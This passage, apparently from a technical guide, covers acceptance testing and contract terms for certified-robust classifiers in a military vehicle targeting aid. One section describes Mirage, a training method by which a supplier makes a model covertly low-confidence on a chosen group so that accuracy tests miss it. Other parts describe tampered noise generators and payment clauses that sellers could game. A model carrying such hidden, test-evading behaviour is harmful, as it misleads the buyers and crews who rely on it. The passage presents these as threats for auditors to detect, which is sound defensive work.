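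For a more direct check, the tester can recertify 50 of the images on another machine with an unrelated generator and compare the vote counts with those in the log. For an image with a true share of 98%, two runs of 100,000 copies with untampered noise will rarely differ by more than 250 votes. Tampered noise that moved the share by one percentage point would change the count by about 1,000. The extra runs are only for checking the generator, and the scores from the first run stand unless the check fails.

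### Networks trained to be unsure

A supplier can also distort the results through how it trains the network. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) studies a dishonest lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains its model to be unsure about those applicants, so the system abstains on them, apparently out of caution.

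The training method, called Mirage, uses the ordinary objective for most inputs. For the chosen group, it pushes the model towards nearly equal scores for all labels, with a small advantage for the correct one, so the model still gives the right label but with low confidence. One experiment targeted willow trees, which made up 1% of a set of photographs. Overall accuracy was 84% before and after, and accuracy on willows stayed at 92%, so a test that counted only correct labels would not have detected the change.

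A seller of targeting aids could have a commercial motive to do something similar. If the contract scores only the images that the aid labels, or caps only total abstentions, the seller gains by making the aid abstain on a vehicle type it often mislabels. Someone working for an opponent might make it abstain on the opponent's newest tank.

Rabanser and colleagues did not test smoothed classifiers, and the effect on them is uncertain. Their systems abstain when the model's confidence is low, whereas PREDICT counts labels regardless of confidence. If a network gave the right label only slightly more confidence than the others on every noisy copy, the vote would still be unanimous. However, noise is more likely to change the label when the margin is small, so the vote would probably split more often.

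The proposed remedy compares the model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Predictions made with 60% confidence should be right about 60% of the time, so if the model reports 60% confidence on the willows but is right 92% of the time, its stated confidence is too low. A mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove bad faith, because it can have innocent causes such as poor training. The check fails if the auditor's images include too few from the affected group.

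The method protects the supplier's secrets with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that lets the auditor verify the result of this comparison without seeing the network. For a large image network, the proof took about 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image. Each proof covered a single run of the network, so proving 100 noisy copies of one image could take over nine hours. A buyer who holds the frozen aid and runs the test itself doesn't need the proof.

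The images are the harder part for the buyer. If the targeted vehicle makes up 1% of the collection, a random draw of 500 images will contain about five of it. The aid could abstain on all five and lose only one percentage point. The buyer should assemble a separate set of, say, 30 images of each vehicle type that matters, taken in similar conditions, and count PREDICT's abstentions by type. If the normal rate is 5%, six or more abstentions among 30 images would occur by chance about once in 300 tests. An aid that abstained on half the images of one type would almost certainly reach six. The tester should keep these images out of the 500 that decide acceptance, because the pass mark assumes a random draw.

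## Writing the contract clause and applying it after delivery

Suppose the draft contract for the vehicle aid covers robustness in one sentence: "The system shall be 90% certified robust at 99.9% confidence." The sentence gives no radius, does not mention wrong labels or abstentions, and leaves open what the 99.9% refers to. At least five very different aids could satisfy it.

| How the seller shows compliance | What the crew gets |
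|---|---|
| The aid certifies 450 of 500 images at a radius of 0.01 | Almost no protection |
| The aid calls every vehicle hostile and earns 500 certificates | Wrong labels on all 300 friendly and civilian vehicles |
| The aid answers 50 easy images and certifies 45 of them | No answer on 90% of images |
| The aid certifies 450 images with 100,000 noisy copies, but uses 20 in the field | An aid that a change of 0.3 can make abstain more than four times in five |
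| A quick check with an average error rate of 0.1% approves 450 images | Errors that may all fall on one type of vehicle |

Adding "at a radius of 0.5" to the clause would exclude only the first of these aids. A seller could still measure the radius on pixel values from 0 to 255, where 0.5 equals about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The sentence is also risky for an honest seller. If the 99.9% applies to each certificate, 450 passes out of 500 are enough. If the buyer later insists that it applies to the aid's overall rate, the aid needs about 470 passes.

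A comparison such as "at least as robust as the current system" would be no clearer. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing warns that a requirement to detect targets "as well as humans" does not specify whether the standard is the best human or the average one, or whether it applies to peak or typical performance.

### An illustrative clause

The wording below is an illustration for the running example, not legal advice. It is written for an aid that both nominates targets and warns the crew.

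1. For each image, the aid gives a correct label, a wrong label or an abstention. A missing or late result counts as an abstention.
2. The Government draws 500 images at random from a collection the Contractor has not seen: 200 of hostile, 200 of friendly and 100 of civilian vehicles. Every score counts all the images in its group, including abstentions.
3. At least 412 of the 500 images shall receive the correct label and a certified radius of at least 0.5. The radius is an L2 distance on pixel values from 0 to 1, before any rescaling.
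4. The Government runs CERTIFY once on each image, with σ = 0.25, n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = one in a million. The guarantee shall hold for each image separately.
5. The delivered aid shall run PREDICT with σ = 0.25, 1,000 fresh noisy copies and α = one in a million for each image, and shall respond within two seconds.
6. At least 412 images shall have the correct label and an answering radius of at least 0.4, with a 99% chance of an answer at the settings in term 5.
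7. In one run of PREDICT on the same images, serious errors and abstentions shall stay within the limits for each class. A serious error is a hostile vehicle labelled friendly or civilian, or a friendly or civilian vehicle labelled hostile.
8. When the aid abstains, it shall display "no answer, identify visually", hide the leading label and block the nomination. The weapon shall not fire until the crew clears the caution.
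9. The aid shall log the time, software version, settings, votes for each label and result for every image. The Government may use and share the log without restriction.

| Class | Images | Serious errors allowed | Abstentions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 200 | 14 | 14 |
| Friendly | 200 | 5 | 14 |
| Civilian | 100 | 1 | 5 |

These limits give the buyer at least 90% confidence, for each entry, that the true rate is below a chosen ceiling. The ceiling is 5% for serious errors on friendly and civilian vehicles and 10% for everything else.

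When a class has few test images, an aid that meets the ceiling can still fail the test. An aid that abstains on 5% of civilian vehicles is well within the 10% ceiling, but it would fail about 38% of the time by abstaining on more than five of 100 images. To pass nine times in ten, it would need a true rate of about 3%. The buyer can reduce this risk to the seller by testing more civilian images.

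Term 6 matters mainly if the seller later asks to save computing time by using fewer copies. Any image that passes term 3 has an answering radius of about 0.43 with 1,000 copies, but with 100 copies, an image that only just passes would have an answering radius of 0.26. The seller would then need a stronger network to make up the difference.

### What acceptance settles

Under US federal procurement rules, a buyer has the most power before it accepts the goods. The standard inspection clause for fixed-price supply contracts, 52.246-2, makes acceptance conclusive except for latent defects, fraud and gross mistakes amounting to fraud, "or as otherwise provided in the contract". A latent defect is one that exists at acceptance but would not be revealed by a reasonable inspection. If an exception applies, the government can require the contractor to correct or replace the goods at no extra charge.

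The government is rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which prescribes this clause. Since 1 February 2026, defence contracting officers have had to use a revised Part 46, on quality assurance, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* (2026). The revised text, published online as *FAR Overhaul*, still prescribes 52.246-2 for fixed-price supply contracts above a set value. The wording of the clause is in Part 52. The Department of Energy (2025) posted model text for both parts together. A drafter should check the version in force on the day of signature.

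The formal rulemaking is unfinished. Edwards (2026), in *FAR Council Issues 4 Proposed Rules Under Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Initiative*, reported the first proposals, covering 19 parts, in June. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* reported that the council had begun eight of 12 planned rulemakings by September. The September round did not include Part 46, and its proposals gave no date for final rules. The defence deviation stays in force until the department withdraws it or it is incorporated into the regulations.

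Several provisions of the revised Part 46 affect the acceptance test. If the government is slow to give notice of rejection, the product can count as accepted by law, so the contract should set a deadline for analysing the results. The contractor ordinarily gets a chance to correct a failed product within the delivery schedule, but the government can charge the contractor for the retest. For commercial products, the government must normally rely on the contractor's own quality checks before the contractor offers the product for acceptance, so a program office that buys the aid as a commercial product should confirm that it can still run the test itself.

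A contracting officer can also accept an aid that fails. If the failure is major or critical, the officer needs technical advice that the aid is safe to use and will do its job, and must obtain a price reduction or something else of value. If acceptance is conditional, the contractor must fix the problem by a set date, and the government generally withholds at least enough money to cover the repair. Even with a price reduction, accepting 405 passes instead of 412 would raise the buyer's risk from about 10% to 31%.

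### Defect or agreed risk

Suppose a certificate from the acceptance test later proves false. The Department of War's warranty rules define a defect as any characteristic that does not comply with the contract. If the contract requires only a passing score from a specified procedure, the aid complied and the false certificate is part of the agreed risk. If the contract also requires 80% of all such images to meet the radius, a true rate of 76% is a breach, even if the aid passed the test.

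The parties could still disagree about whether that breach was latent. The buyer would argue that a reasonable test of 500 images did not reveal it. The seller would reply that a larger test would have revealed it, and that the buyer accepted a 10% risk to save money. The contract can settle this in advance, as in the following example.

| Later discovery | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A certificate was false, although everyone followed the procedure | Agreed risk, with no remedy |
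| The contractor supplied the wrong files, settings or noise software | Defect, whenever the Government finds it |
| A new test of 2,000 images within a year gives fewer than 1,570 passes | Defect, which the contractor must correct |

An aid that truly meets 80% would fail the 2,000-image test less than 5% of the time. An aid at 78% would fail about 70% of the time, and one at 76% would almost always fail. The new images must come from the same source as the originals, or the seller could fairly blame a change in conditions.

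The contract also needs a way to show that a certificate was false. An attack that changes the smoothed classifier's label within the certified radius would do so, but may be hard to find. A simpler check is to draw a million fresh noisy copies of the input and count the votes. If the vote share is clearly below the lower bound that CERTIFY gave, the bound was wrong, although the label might still hold across the whole radius. At α = one in a million, a software error or a faulty log is a more likely explanation than bad luck, so the parties should investigate before they treat the failure as agreed risk.

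The right to a correction after the one-year test is a warranty. Part 46 requires a warranty to state what it covers, how long it lasts and what remedies it provides, and to apply even after acceptance. In many defence contracts, the chief of the contracting office must approve the warranty. Cost-reimbursement contracts generally can't include warranty terms beyond those in their standard clauses.

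If the warranty has expired and no other remedy exists, the contracting officer must ask the contractor to repair or replace a faulty product free of charge, but the contractor can refuse.

The FAR generally doesn't apply to other-transaction agreements, which the Pentagon uses mainly for research and prototypes, because they are not procurement contracts. The parties have to write their own rules on inspection, acceptance, hidden defects and repairs, or copy the standard clause into the agreement. They should also state whether passing the certificate test counts as completing the prototype successfully, because the Pentagon can award a production contract without a new competition after a successful prototype.

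### What the defence testing guidance covers

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, on operational testing of AI, does not mention abstention or set a confidence level. It defines accuracy as the percentage of a model's predictions that are correct on a given dataset. The guidebook on developmental testing uses the fraction of correct outputs and lists four possible outcomes for a classifier: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Neither definition makes clear whether an abstention counts as a prediction or an output. Aid A from the earlier comparison gave 450 correct labels, 10 wrong ones and 40 abstentions, so its accuracy is 90% if abstentions count and 98% if they do not. If a contract only cites the guidance, the parties could dispute which figure applies.

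Both documents are more useful on monitoring. The manual requires a plan for spotting changes in the design or environment that may call for more testing. It also requires testers to support monitoring of the fielded system, including automatic alerts and ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The guidebook says that detecting such changes may require recording inputs and outputs that aren't needed for any single mission, and that the buyer has to contract for this data. The recording equipment adds weight and uses power, which is a reason to specify it before the seller designs the hardware.

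The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose latest entry is from April 2026, lists no replacement for the guidebook. But the log is incomplete. It omits a September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025), which recommends continuous and adversarial testing. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has recommended that the Pentagon's weapon test policies require repeated rounds of testing and continuing input from users. A long contract should therefore include a price for retests, even if current policy does not yet require them.

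### When a certificate lapses

A certificate applies only to one base classifier, one noise level and one image. Some changes after delivery invalidate it, while others affect only what the buyer can infer from the test.

| Change after delivery | Effect on the test results | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or compressed network weights | Certificates lapse | The whole test, on new images |
| New noise level σ | Certificates lapse | The whole test, on new images |
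| New cropping, resizing or contrast adjustment | Certificates lapse | The whole test, on new images |
| New camera or theatre of operations | Certificates hold for the old images, but the score may not apply to the new ones | The whole test, on images from the new source |
| Fewer copies or a different α in the field | Certificates hold, but the answering radius and abstention rate change | PREDICT, and the answering radius from the log |
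| New message or fallback | Certificates hold | The trial with crews |

An image can lose its certificate after an update that the seller may describe as minor because overall accuracy barely moved. The certifiable radius shrinks when a smaller share of the image's noisy copies get the right label. At σ = 0.25, a drop in that share from 98% to 97% reduces the radius from about 0.51 to 0.47, even though the predicted label stays the same.

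Frequent updates raise the buyer's risk just as retries do. With twelve updates a year, each just short of the requirement, the chance that at least one passes is 72% at a pass mark of 412 and below 10% at 422. Twelve tests would also need 6,000 images that the seller hasn't seen. According to the manual, the independent test dataset is expected to grow over time, so the contract should state who pays for collecting and labelling the new images.

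The seller may need to send an urgent fix before a full retest is possible. The contract can allow this for a limited period if the crew can return to the tested version and knows that the fixed version has no valid certificates.

### Tracking abstentions in service

Suppose the aid abstained on 25 of the 500 test images, or 5%. At 600 images an hour, the crew should expect about 30 abstentions. If the images are independent, 47 or more in an hour would occur by chance about once in 500 hours, so 47 is a reasonable alarm level. If the abstention rate rose to 10%, the alarm would go off within an hour about 97% of the time. A rise to 5.5% would rarely trigger it, but would usually show up in the total for a 40-hour week.

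Two adjustments make the alarm more reliable. Successive pictures of one vehicle tend to produce the same result, so the software should count each vehicle once and set the alarm level for that smaller count. The tested rate is uncertain because 25 abstentions in 500 images are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 7%. The buyer can use the first few weeks of service to set a more exact baseline, but should first check that the field rate falls within that range. Otherwise an unusually high abstention rate in those weeks could become the baseline.

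A rise in abstentions may come from new conditions, a fault or an attack. The quickest check is to run 50 stored images through the vehicle's computer with a fixed noise seed kept only for this purpose. If the vote counts differ from those recorded at delivery by more than rounding would explain, the software or hardware has changed. If they match, the cause is probably outside the classifier, such as a dirty lens, fog, an unfamiliar vehicle or an attack. Technicians can check the lens and compare the times and places of the abstentions with the weather. An increase limited to one type of vehicle, or to one stretch of road in clear weather, is a better reason to suspect an attack than an increase everywhere.

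The buyer and seller can also use the stored images to decide who pays. The contract can make the seller repair the aid if the stored images give different counts, and have the buyer pay for retraining if they don't. A clause that makes the seller responsible for abstentions caused by changes within the answering radius would require measuring those changes, which no one in the field can do without the unaltered image.

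A sharp fall in abstentions should also trigger an alarm. If a fault reduced the noise to zero, every copy of an image would be identical, so every vote would be unanimous and the aid would never abstain. It would appear to be working unusually well while giving no protection.

To detect whether the aid has started to mislabel vehicles confidently, the buyer can save a random 1% of answered images, about six an hour, and have analysts label them later. These errors can't be found from the abstention rate or by reviewing only the abstentions.

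### Paying for the right behaviour

The developmental testing guidebook gives the example of an office that rewards workers for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy forms. The example illustrates a problem with the rewards used to train models, but a payment clause can fail in the same way.

If the contract deducts $100 for every abstention and nothing for a wrong label, the seller's cheapest response is again to switch abstention off. In the ImageNet results with 100 copies, that would save the seller $1,200 and add about eight wrong labels per 100 images. If the contract penalizes only wrong labels, the seller can avoid the penalty by having the aid abstain on anything doubtful.

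When a contract penalizes both wrong labels and abstentions, Chow's rule gives the error probability below which the seller does better to answer than to abstain. If a wrong label costs the seller $1,000 and an abstention costs $100, that threshold is 10%. If the penalties are $200 and $100, it is 50%.

Such penalties are hard to apply in the field. The software counts abstentions automatically, but someone has to establish what each vehicle was to find the wrong labels. A contract that bases payment on field data will therefore tend to penalise only abstentions, even if its drafter meant to balance them against wrong labels. Field abstentions also depend on the weather and the opponent, so a sensible seller would raise its price to cover that risk. Payments for accuracy and abstention should depend on periodic tests with known labels, while payments for field service can depend on how quickly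 the seller repairs faults.

A bonus tied to certified accuracy needs a large test set. On 500 images, an aid with a true certified accuracy of 85% will typically score about 1.6 points above or below that by chance. At $100,000 a point, the seller could gain or lose $160,000 with no difference in the product. Testing on 2,000 images would halve the effect of chance.
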